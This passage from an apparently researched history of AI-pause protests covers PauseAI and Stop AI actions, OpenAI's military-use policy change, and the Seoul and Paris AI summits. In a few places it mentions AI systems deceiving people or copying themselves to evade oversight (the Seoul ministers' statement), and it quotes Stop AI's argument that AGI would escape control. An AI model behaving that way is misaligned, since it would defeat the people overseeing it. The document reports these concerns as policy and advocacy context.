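PauseAI's protesters gathered at 6am on 1 November. The Oxford Scientist called them "a small group", and there is no known headcount. In its call to protest, PauseAI (2023) praised the government for acknowledging the risks, funding safety work and organising the summit. It then asked for "an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development", a blunter demand than those it made for 21 October. PauseAI thought the government was assuming there were many years left to prepare for AGI. Over 18 months, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for the first AGI from 2047 to 2026.

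It rained during the protest at Bletchley Park. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) described high metal fences, road blocks, and dozens of police on foot, bicycles and horses. One placard read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer", and another "Just don't build AGI". Kabir Kumar, one of the protesters, said of an eight-year-old sister, "I would like her to live to become an adult."

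There is no record of the protesters speaking to delegates, and the fences made it unlikely. Rowley could not get close enough to see the park's grass. The protesters had more success with journalists. PauseAI noted coverage in New Scientist, and both Rowley and The Oxford Scientist quoted PauseAI's members. After leaving the summit, Sunak warned that it was "important not to be alarmist".

Other campaigners were trying to reach the public in London that week. The Campaign for AI Safety put up a few billboards asking for a pause, and Control AI ran a larger campaign. A poll by Control AI and YouGov found that 60 per cent of people in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A British petition for a worldwide moratorium, promoted by the Campaign for AI Safety, had 48 signatures at the time. The two figures are compatible, since agreeing with a pollster takes less effort than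 finding and signing a petition, but the campaigners seem to have organised little of this support.

### How much of PauseAI's request the summit met

In May, PauseAI had asked governments for a summit and a pause. Governments held a summit, though there is no evidence that the protests led to it, and no pause followed. PauseAI had wanted a summit to start work on an international agreement, and Bletchley made a little progress towards one. The United States and China signed the same warning about catastrophic harm, and the governments planned to meet again, but none agreed to limit what companies could train.

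Stewart told The Oxford Scientist that the outcome was "not sufficient" and that only a ban on building superintelligence would be. Clifford had ruled out a pause before the protesters arrived, so the lack of one in the outcome is weak evidence of how persuasive they were on the day. The October protests had been the better chance to influence the delegates, but there is no sign that any government changed its position in the eleven days before the summit.

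## January to May 2024: OpenAI's military-use rule and the Seoul summit

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the rules for using its products and dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. A month later PauseAI and a smaller group, No AGI, protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. They told the company to stop working with the Pentagon and to stop trying to build AGI. In May PauseAI directed its protests at governments again, holding them in 13 countries about a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul.

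### The old rule and the new one

Until 10 January, OpenAI's usage policies for ChatGPT and its other products prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and the examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version, *Usage policies*, omitted the words "military and warfare". It required customers to comply with the law and said "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others". Its examples of harm still included developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of a service or system. An army that used ChatGPT to process purchase orders would have broken the old rule as written, but probably not the new one.

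OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept reported it on 12 January in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), and Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that it had mostly gone unnoticed until then. OpenAI had rewritten much of the page at the same time, to make it "clearer" and "more readable". Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because people all over the world now used its tools. Felix would not say whether the new rule excluded all military use, but he said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology for weapons, injury or destruction. In a statement to Engadget, printed in *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), OpenAI also listed surveillance of communications as a forbidden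 use.

Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools for open-source software and had held early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. She gave no further details. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), Makanju called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it ruled out projects like these. Stars and Stripes (2024) also quotes her as saying that "democracies need to be in the lead on this technology".

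OpenAI had started the cybersecurity work before it changed the rule. In August 2023 it announced that it was joining the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to find software that repairs security flaws automatically. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with it. The project was public and defensive, but OpenAI told Engadget that it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such work.

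Critics were more worried about what the new wording might allow later. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law, although much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons in the narrow sense. That support might include a command system that helps soldiers choose targets. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the new language vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it.

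The old ban may have restrained the armed forces less than its wording implied. In 2023, OpenAI refused to say whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

### The protest at OpenAI, 12 February

The protesters gathered on a Monday evening, as OpenAI's employees were leaving work. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported "dozens" of protesters, which is too vague to show whether the crowd was larger than the 30 to 40 people who had protested in San Francisco in October.

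Sam Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name No AGI before co-founding Stop AI later that year. In a November 2025 statement, PauseAI US said that it had done most of the organising and that the protest had been legal and nonviolent. PauseAI US had strong reasons to distance itself from Kirchner at the time, and the statement comes from a forum user who reproduced it below WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. VentureBeat mentioned no arrests.

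In the event description, the organisers told OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. They also demanded that it stop developing AGI, and they pleaded with its engineers to quit.

Elmore and Kirchner disagreed about how long the halt should last. Elmore wanted it to last until AGI was safe. Kirchner thought nobody should build AGI at all, and suggested research on whole brain emulation (reproducing a human brain in a computer) instead. One of his reasons was what he called the psychological threat. If AGI did everything for people, they would no longer need jobs, and many would lose the meaning they find in work. Proof that AGI was safe would not answer this objection, because even a perfectly obedient AGI could take over everyone's work. The two groups could protest together because both wanted OpenAI to stop now. Their disagreement about the length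 of the halt would matter only if somebody solved the safety problem, though they soon fell out over tactics as well.

OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the protest. It kept working with the Pentagon, and a later deal brought protesters back in 2026, as Futurism's *Against the Machine* reports.

### Why a policy change made a good target

After the Meta protest, Elmore had planned to campaign only for a pause, but in February she again added a demand about a particular company's actions. OpenAI had deleted its rule against military use, a decision that was easier to explain than Meta's release of model weights.

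PauseAI's usual argument rests on a forecast that AI may escape human control, which passers-by cannot check and experts disagree about. By contrast, anyone could compare OpenAI's old military-use policy with the new one, and the company did not deny the change. OpenAI could also have met the protesters' demand on military use without waiting for its competitors or a treaty.

Elmore used the change to argue for regulation. "Self governance is not enough for these companies," she told VentureBeat. She also cited the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman had said that June that the board could fire him, but when it tried, he was back as chief executive within days. Elmore asked what the point of such policies was if they didn't stop OpenAI from doing anything it wanted. People can accept this argument even if they think human extinction is far-fetched, because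 it only requires doubting that a company will keep its own rules when they become inconvenient.

But it is a weaker argument for a pause, because OpenAI could have restored the ban on military use and gone on developing AGI as fast as before. Elmore said she would be "so happy" if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military, which she called an important boundary, but ending it would have done little about the danger that led her to start protesting.

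In an early version of the event description, the organisers said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission. They corrected this because only the usage policy had changed. The description still said that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, but it did not mention that the known work concerned cybersecurity and suicide prevention. A critic who was also worried about AI argued that most people would take this to mean weapons or combat, and that some had come to the protest for that reason. By the critic's account, three or four of those present were pro-Palestinian activists who feared that OpenAI's technology might be helping Israel.

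The critic also pointed out that the usage policy covered OpenAI's publicly available services. OpenAI could have agreed to different terms with the Pentagon in a separate contract, under the old policy or the new one. If so, deleting the words removed less of a barrier than the protesters suggested. Still, Makanju's remark about a "blanket prohibition" shows that people had understood the old rule as a limit on OpenAI's military work.

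Elmore replied that she had not expected people to assume the work involved combat or weapons, and she regretted communicating badly. She had meant the military demand as a small request alongside the larger one for a pause. Her complaint that OpenAI had dropped a published rule without telling anyone was sound, but the organisers could have made that complaint just as well while explaining what the Pentagon work was.

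### 13 May: protests before the Seoul summit

PauseAI's second coordinated protest day fell on a Monday, eight days before the summit opened. PauseAI's *About Us* counts protests in 13 countries, more than twice the six that Elmore had announced in October. Gordon's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) gives the same total and names the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted 14 cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. San Francisco also had a protest, and PauseAI had announced one in Berlin. Since two of the cities were American, the two totals agree only if each of the other 12 countries had exactly one protest. Both totals probably came from PauseAI.

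Reporters gave turnout figures for only two cities. Gordon saw "20 or so" people in London, and KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported about a dozen in San Francisco. If every city had matched London, the total would have been about 280. The San Francisco crowd was smaller than those of October and February, perhaps partly because this protest took place on a Monday morning, whereas the October one was on a Saturday and the February one after office hours. The movement had spread to more countries, but there is no sign that individual protests had grown.

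In London, the protesters stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". Their reasons ranged from present harms to human extinction. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that AI companies could not be trusted because of how they treated their workers and because they were "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost work since ChatGPT came out, but told Gordon she was protesting mainly because she feared future models. Anthony Bailey, who now leads PauseAI's software team, worried that the systems people could most easily lose control of might also be the most profitable, so companies would naturally build them unless somebody dissuaded them.

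In San Francisco, the protesters again appealed to OpenAI's staff. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 with new audio and video abilities. The company did not reply when KQED asked for comment.

### The message to ministers

The protesters were mainly addressing the ministers who would meet in Seoul. In a statement quoted by DailyAI, PauseAI said it wanted to convince them "to be the adults in the room" and to understand that only they could solve the problem. Joep Meindertsma again asked for an international treaty, and PauseAI wanted the summit's main aim to be setting up the international agency it had proposed.

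In its call to protest, PauseAI (2024) otherwise repeated its requests from October almost unchanged, including a ban on building superintelligence. In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, it also proposed that delegates learn how neural networks work and why alignment is hard before they negotiated a treaty. PauseAI suggested requiring them to study beforehand and then teaching them for a few days at the summit itself, which in the end lasted two days.

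As precedents for the treaty, PauseAI cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which banned or restricted long-lasting poisons such as DDT. Both show that countries can agree to give up profitable products. But governments made those treaties after scientists had identified harm from particular chemicals, whereas PauseAI wanted a treaty about systems that nobody had built. DailyAI similarly wrote that world leaders accepted the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change, the targets of earlier campaigns, more widely than those of AI.

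PauseAI had to rely on forecasts here, and it overstated them. Its call described human extinction as "not only" possible "but also likely", citing average estimates that ranged from 9 to 40 per cent, all below an even chance. A 40 per cent risk to everyone's life would still be enormous, so PauseAI did not need the word "likely". Experts were also divided. Gordon noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, thought AI might cause human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, said people were exploiting fear of the technology.

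PauseAI was already worried that the summit would achieve little. Far fewer people were due to attend than had gone to Bletchley Park. The Brazilian government and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had declined to come. South Korea had agreed only to host a small, partly virtual meeting before a larger summit in France.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

World leaders met by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on international cooperation (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They also endorsed closer cooperation on the science of AI safety. The organisers had added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda (CSIS, *The AI Seoul Summit*). PauseAI had asked the organisers to put safety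 first.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, beyond which a model would be too dangerous to develop or release without adequate safeguards. The ministers gave two examples of dangerous abilities in their statement, which is summarised in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A model might give terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The governments hoped to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France.

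The ministers' statement at Seoul was closer to what PauseAI wanted than the Bletchley Declaration had been, since governments must decide which models are dangerous before they can forbid them. But the signatories agreed only to develop thresholds for danger, and did not commit to stopping a company that crossed one. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement, though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. This was a step backwards for a movement that wanted a treaty binding every country with advanced AI.

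### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The summit's most specific result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by 16 organisations that the British and South Korean governments published on 21 May. The organisations were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

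Each company promised to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the summit in France. The promises have eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What each company promised to do |
| --- | --- |
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close its models come to them |
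| III | Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go no further unless it can bring the risk back below |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | Give people inside the company clear responsibility for it, with enough resources |
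| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part |

Suppose a company sets a threshold at a model that could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under paragraph I, the company tests its new model for this ability, and under paragraph II, it checks whether the result is close to the threshold. If it is, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for such help and blocking those requests. It then judges how much risk remains. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy the model at all.

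The last promise is a kind of pause that applies to one company and one model, regardless of what competitors do. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described it as a promise not to release models beyond a certain level of risk, but the companies also promised not to develop them. Kim and Chan (2024), in *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI*, described the pledge as pulling the plug if the companies could not rein in the most extreme risks.

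Each company chose its own thresholds. It was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its own government as appropriate, explain how it had decided, and give specific examples of intolerable risks. It was also supposed to be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But a company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and it would judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also change its approach, as long as it publicly explained why.

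PauseAI had argued since 2023 that companies would not stop while their competitors carried on. Yet a company that reached its threshold and kept its word would have to stop even if its competitors did not. It would be tempted to raise the threshold or judge its safeguards generously, and no government had promised to penalise a company that did so.

*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, was ambivalent about the companies' promises. The companies had basically promised to adopt responsible scaling policies, which tie the development of stronger models to safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had documents of this kind. The writer partly thought this was the best promise one could hope for, short of every company adopting the same specific policy. But the writer also thought almost nobody checked what the existing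 policies contained or whether companies followed them, so a company could publish a nearly meaningless one without anyone noticing. The writer regretted that the companies had said nothing about alignment, or about the risks of using powerful models internally before releasing them. A company might create a serious danger by using unreleased models to speed up its own AI research.

Outsiders could more easily check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, whether it contained thresholds, and whether the company had reported on how it was applying them. But a company could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets and do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company was still expected to share the details with trusted bodies, including its own government as appropriate.

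The protesters had not asked for these promises, and nothing suggests that the demonstrations of 13 May produced them. They were still useful to PauseAI because, like OpenAI's old rule on military use, they were public statements of what a company would do, this time made by 16 organisations. In 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments.

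## June 2024 to February 2025: the first blockades and the Paris summit

In September 2024 two former PauseAI protesters, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, began blocking the road and doors outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Their new group, Stop AI, wanted a permanent ban on AGI and was willing to break the law to get it. PauseAI kept to lawful protest, and in February 2025 it called demonstrations in 18 cities, timed around the third AI summit, in Paris.

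### Why Stop AI's founders turned to blockades

Kirchner and Reichstadter had fallen out with PauseAI over its ban on illegal protest. They had wanted, for example, to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, according to a PauseAI US statement below WIRED's article.

Goldman reports that in 2022 Reichstadter chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign in Oakland. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician who had studied neuroscience, came from Seattle. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Stop AI consisted mostly of a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Another member, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

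UnHerd compares Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups that used civil disobedience. Stop AI hoped to rally 3.5 per cent of the American population, or about 12 million people, according to a summary of The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner said that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies", but that the general public would not find even a complete stop to AGI radical.

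One of the organisers explained the plan in October 2024, in the forum post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Protesters would sit in front of OpenAI's gate and let the police arrest them. After their release they would return and block it again, until a court kept them in jail to await trial. They would then plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results. If it worked, Stop AI expected to be free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres.

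Stop AI said in its press release that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly blocking entrances. The organiser hoped more modestly that a few people could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention. In the organiser's view, many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies need. This view was more realistic, because OpenAI had more than one office and the group would have to keep replacing blockaders who were jailed.

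The organiser cited a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI. He or she did not expect most of them to feel strongly about it yet, because answering a poll takes little commitment. A blockade was partly meant to show these people that they could act too.

### The argument that extinction was almost certain

In its press release, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent. The organiser defended this figure by arguing that nobody can test whether an AGI is safe before one exists, that no mathematical model could capture everything a self-modifying machine might do to its surroundings, and that complex machines eventually fail in ways their engineers did not expect. An AGI would also run on hardware whose manufacture and upkeep require conditions that can kill people, such as extreme temperatures.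 Components that happened to bring about the conditions they needed would be copied more often, much as in natural selection. The organiser concluded that, over a long enough time, these pressures would kill everyone, whatever goals the AGI started with.

The argument depends heavily on what "long enough" means. If the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year, the total would take about 460 years to pass 99 per cent. If engineers could keep lowering the yearly risk, the total might never reach that level. The organiser thought that control on this scale was impossible in principle, but many researchers who fear AGI disagree. Even if the argument is right, it concerns the distant future, so it fits poorly with a legal defence based on an emergency. The organiser rested that defence on harms OpenAI was already causing, such as using people's texts and images without permission and making disinformation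 and deepfakes easier to produce.

Similar complaints had already prompted a protest in July 2024, when five people gathered outside a San Francisco home linked to Altman, according to Local News Matters' *Outside purported home of OpenAI's CEO, protesters decry AI risks, urge regulations* (2024). They wanted protection for workers whose jobs AI might take and payment for the people whose work companies used to train it. Labour groups organised the protest, and its speakers did not call for a ban on AGI.

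Stop AI's members disagreed about how soon the danger would come. The press release warned that AGI might arrive that year, which the organiser said "makes no sense". Kaufmyn later said there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

A commenter on the organiser's post predicted that the 99 per cent figure would hurt the cause, because readers would check what experts thought and find that only a fringe believed it, even among people worried about AI. The commenter added that climate protesters, unlike AI protesters, had a large body of science to point to. Another commenter replied that Extinction Rebellion had become successful even though its claims about extinction also went beyond the scientific evidence. The organiser broadly accepted the criticism of the press release.

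### The blockades, September 2024 to February 2025

Stop AI lists three actions in 2024. On 12 September Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside OpenAI's office at 1515 Third Street. On 24 September they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. They blocked it again on 21 October, as the organiser had announced. There is no headcount for any of them.

Stop AI also held lawful protests. It invited people to stand outside OpenAI with signs after work on 10 January 2025, and said that nobody planned to block a road or a door. Eighteen people signed up.

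The next blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. Stop AI advertised the afternoon as a legal protest under the slogan "Justice For Suchir". Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, had told the New York Times in an article published in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law. He was found dead in his flat the following month, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. In its invitation, Stop AI stated as fact that someone had killed him, while people at the protest called for further investigation. Seventy-five people signed up, about four times as many as in January, but nobody seems to have published a count of those who came.

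The invitation promised a legal protest, but Stop AI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would lock OpenAI's doors. Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, and several protesters sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. The officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. The protesters refused, and the chain was cut off.

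Police arrested three people for trespassing, according to Fox 11's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, which attributes this to the San Francisco Chronicle. The District Attorney says only that officers cited the protesters. Both can be true, because police in California often give people arrested for minor offences a citation and release them instead of taking them to jail.

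| Date | Place | What the protesters blocked | Turnout | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September 2024 | 1515 Third Street | road | no figure found | no figure found |
| 24 September 2024 | 575 Florida Street | entrance | no figure found | no figure found |
| 21 October 2024 | 575 Florida Street | entrance | no figure found | no figure found |
| 22 February 2025 | OpenAI headquarters, Third Street | front door | 75 sign-ups, no count | 3 (Fox 11) |

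Kirchner told the crowd that the protesters would put their bodies on the line to try to stop OpenAI from building AGI. OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade must have interrupted very little work. Local television and KQED still covered it, and Reichstadter later said that the door blockades had "gotten attention around the world".

### PauseAI's rule of lawful protest

Both groups forbid violence, but they differ over obeying the law. A separate rule in PauseAI's code of conduct requires protesters to obey all local, regional and national laws, and to follow police instructions that do not conflict with their rights or safety. Under that rule, a PauseAI protester on 22 February would have had to accept the officers' offer and move to the pavement.

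PauseAI US goes further. Before a protest, its organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site, and they assign a volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the pavement. They also check signs and reject some, for example if a picture of blood might suggest violence. In its statement, PauseAI US said that its mission was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

PauseAI's protests were correspondingly mild. At its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. Anyone could join such a protest without risking a criminal record. A blockade demands much more of each person, so it can show commitment even when few people take part. Stop AI wanted 12 million supporters but relied on actions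 that few people would be willing to join, so it needed both kinds of protest, and its lawful ones gave other supporters a way to take part.

### Why the Paris summit drew protests

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had called its own meeting the AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI and described the new name as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety. That move had already begun in Seoul, where the organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda.

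The programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. PauseAI complained that safety got very little time. In its invitation to the Melbourne protest, *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia*, it accused the summit's organisers of giving in to lobbying.

The French government gave its own reasons, saying in the Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) that AI offered unprecedented opportunities in health, education and work. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that President Emmanuel Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted development to be inclusive and based on consensus. Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025) says the organisers planned to build open public infrastructure for AI under the theme of public interest AI. Macron also said at the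 end of the first day, "We want to accelerate, we want to reduce ..." presumably meaning the gap with the United States and China.

This is a reasonable case for a broader summit. A meeting only about the dangers of the most powerful models has little to offer a country worried about falling behind or depending on a few foreign companies. The organisers still gave safety some attention. ITU's *AI Action Summit report* describes their approach as more pragmatic, looking to "tools not rules". But PauseAI wanted rules, because a company can choose not to use a safety tool. A country trying to catch up also has a reason to oppose the pause PauseAI was asking for.

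Separately from PauseAI's protest, other French critics argued that the summit was pushing AI into too many parts of life. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net attacked the rush to use AI in public services. It had launched a coalition called Hiatus to resist the spread of AI. On the morning of 7 February, students from AGAIP, an anti-industrial assembly, blocked a building of the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences in Paris (AGAIP, 2025). They wanted to cancel classes that celebrated technological progress and to debate the dangers of AI with students.

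### PauseAI's protests, 7 to 11 February

PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed 18 cities in 16 countries, up from 13 in May 2024. The cities included Paris, London, New York, Melbourne, Berlin, Brussels, Prague, three cities in Norway, and the capitals of Chad and both Congos. Details for Zürich and Milan were not yet available. San Francisco, which had taken part in both earlier coordinated protest days, was not on the list.

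This time the protests took place over several days. Melbourne's was on Saturday 8 February and London's on Sunday 9 February, while New York had events on the Sunday and on both days of the summit. In Victoria, Canada, the organisers planned an information session by a fountain, followed by a vigil at twilight, according to *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)*. The *Presentation Document* from Pause IA, PauseAI's French branch, describes plans for a day of talks on AI governance in Paris on the weekend before the summit.

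PauseAI asked delegates to make safety the focus of the summit, work on treaties and regulations against serious and existential risks, plan international bodies to enforce them, and share advice on what each country could do. Delegates could have begun all of this without agreeing to a pause, but Joep Meindertsma still called for one, according to *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025).

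Meindertsma also made the case for it more carefully than PauseAI had before Seoul, when the group called human extinction likely. He now asked leaders to act on "the small chance that things can go very wrong, very soon". He thought people found it hard to fear such an abstract danger. Swan's article gave more concrete reasons for concern: the United States was backing Stargate, a $500 billion plan to speed up AI development, millions of Australians were using the Chinese app DeepSeek, and Google had that week dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

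Turnout figures are scarce again. Jones counted about 20 people in Parliament Square in London. In Melbourne a dozen people had registered by the day before, and the event page eventually showed 13. There are no figures for the other 16 cities, and some of those protests may not have taken place.

London's turnout was about the same as in May 2024. PauseAI UK later estimated that its protests had roughly doubled in size every seven months, and at that rate about 50 people should have come. Miller, who helped run the London protest and is now PauseAI UK's director, later called it an anomaly. He said that he had been busy and had put far less work into it than into other protests, and that attendance always depended strongly on the work spent organising. If so, differences in turnout may partly reflect organisers' effort rather than how many people were worried about AI.

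### What the summit agreed

The London protesters had little reason to expect success. A leaked draft of the summit's statement had already shown very little progress on safety, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris. Miller wanted Britain to lead internationally because it had the largest AI safety institute in the world.

The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, had 58 national signatories according to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* and 60 according to New America. Its aims included making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", but Knott found nothing concrete in it about AI risks or safety. It did not mention the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The statement was a retreat on PauseAI's main concern, since ministers at Seoul had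 hoped to discuss proposals for thresholds of severe risk in France.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI Action Summit* (Coste, 2025). Vice President JD Vance told leaders in Paris that his government was taking an "America First" approach to the race to dominate AI, so the American refusal was not a request for stronger safety rules.

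## June to December 2025: the DeepMind protest, hunger strikes and a lockdown at OpenAI

On Monday 30 June 2025, about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company for breaking promises it had made at the Seoul summit. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. By the end of the year, three men had gone on hunger strike outside AI companies, and OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices because people feared violence from Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Another co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, had been jailed again.

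### The missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying that it beat rival models on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a safety report with the model. Such a report, usually called a model card or system card, describes how a company built a model and tested it for dangerous abilities.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was experimental. Doshi said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, had already tested this one for safety, and would publish a model card when it went into full production. But TIME pointed out that a few days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

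The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. Journalists had asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model, and Google had not answered.

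PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accused Google of breaking two of the eight Seoul commitments. It said Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before release, by publishing its first report late and leaving out any external testing. It also said Google had explicitly violated paragraph VIII, on explaining what part governments and other outsiders play in testing.

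PauseAI had a strong case under paragraph VIII, because Google had promised an explanation and then declined to give one. Its case under paragraph I was weaker, because Google said it had run its tests before the release, and the paragraph sets no date for publishing them. The paragraph also calls for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI quoted that qualification in its full account but left it out of the protest's sign-up page, where it told readers that Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release.

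An older promise matched the complaint about lateness more closely. In July 2023, Google had agreed at the White House to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Fortune (2025), this "almost certainly" covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI mentioned the White House promise but based its case on the Seoul commitments because it wanted to protect the standing of the AI summits and make later regulation easier to pass.

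In its call to protest, PauseAI (2025) accepted that current models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were low, nobody could expect them to keep those promises later, when competition would be fiercer. Companies might take more care as their models became more dangerous, but the Seoul commitments were supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on that.

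### The mock trial, 30 June

The protest followed PauseAI's first conference, PauseCon, held in Shoreditch, east London, the weekend before. Volunteers from several countries came to learn how to organise and how to talk about AI risk. The speakers included Rob Miles, who in 2023 had doubted that campaigning for a pause would do any good. The organisers offered accommodation for up to 50 people. According to PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), they planned to use the gathering to hold their biggest ever protest.

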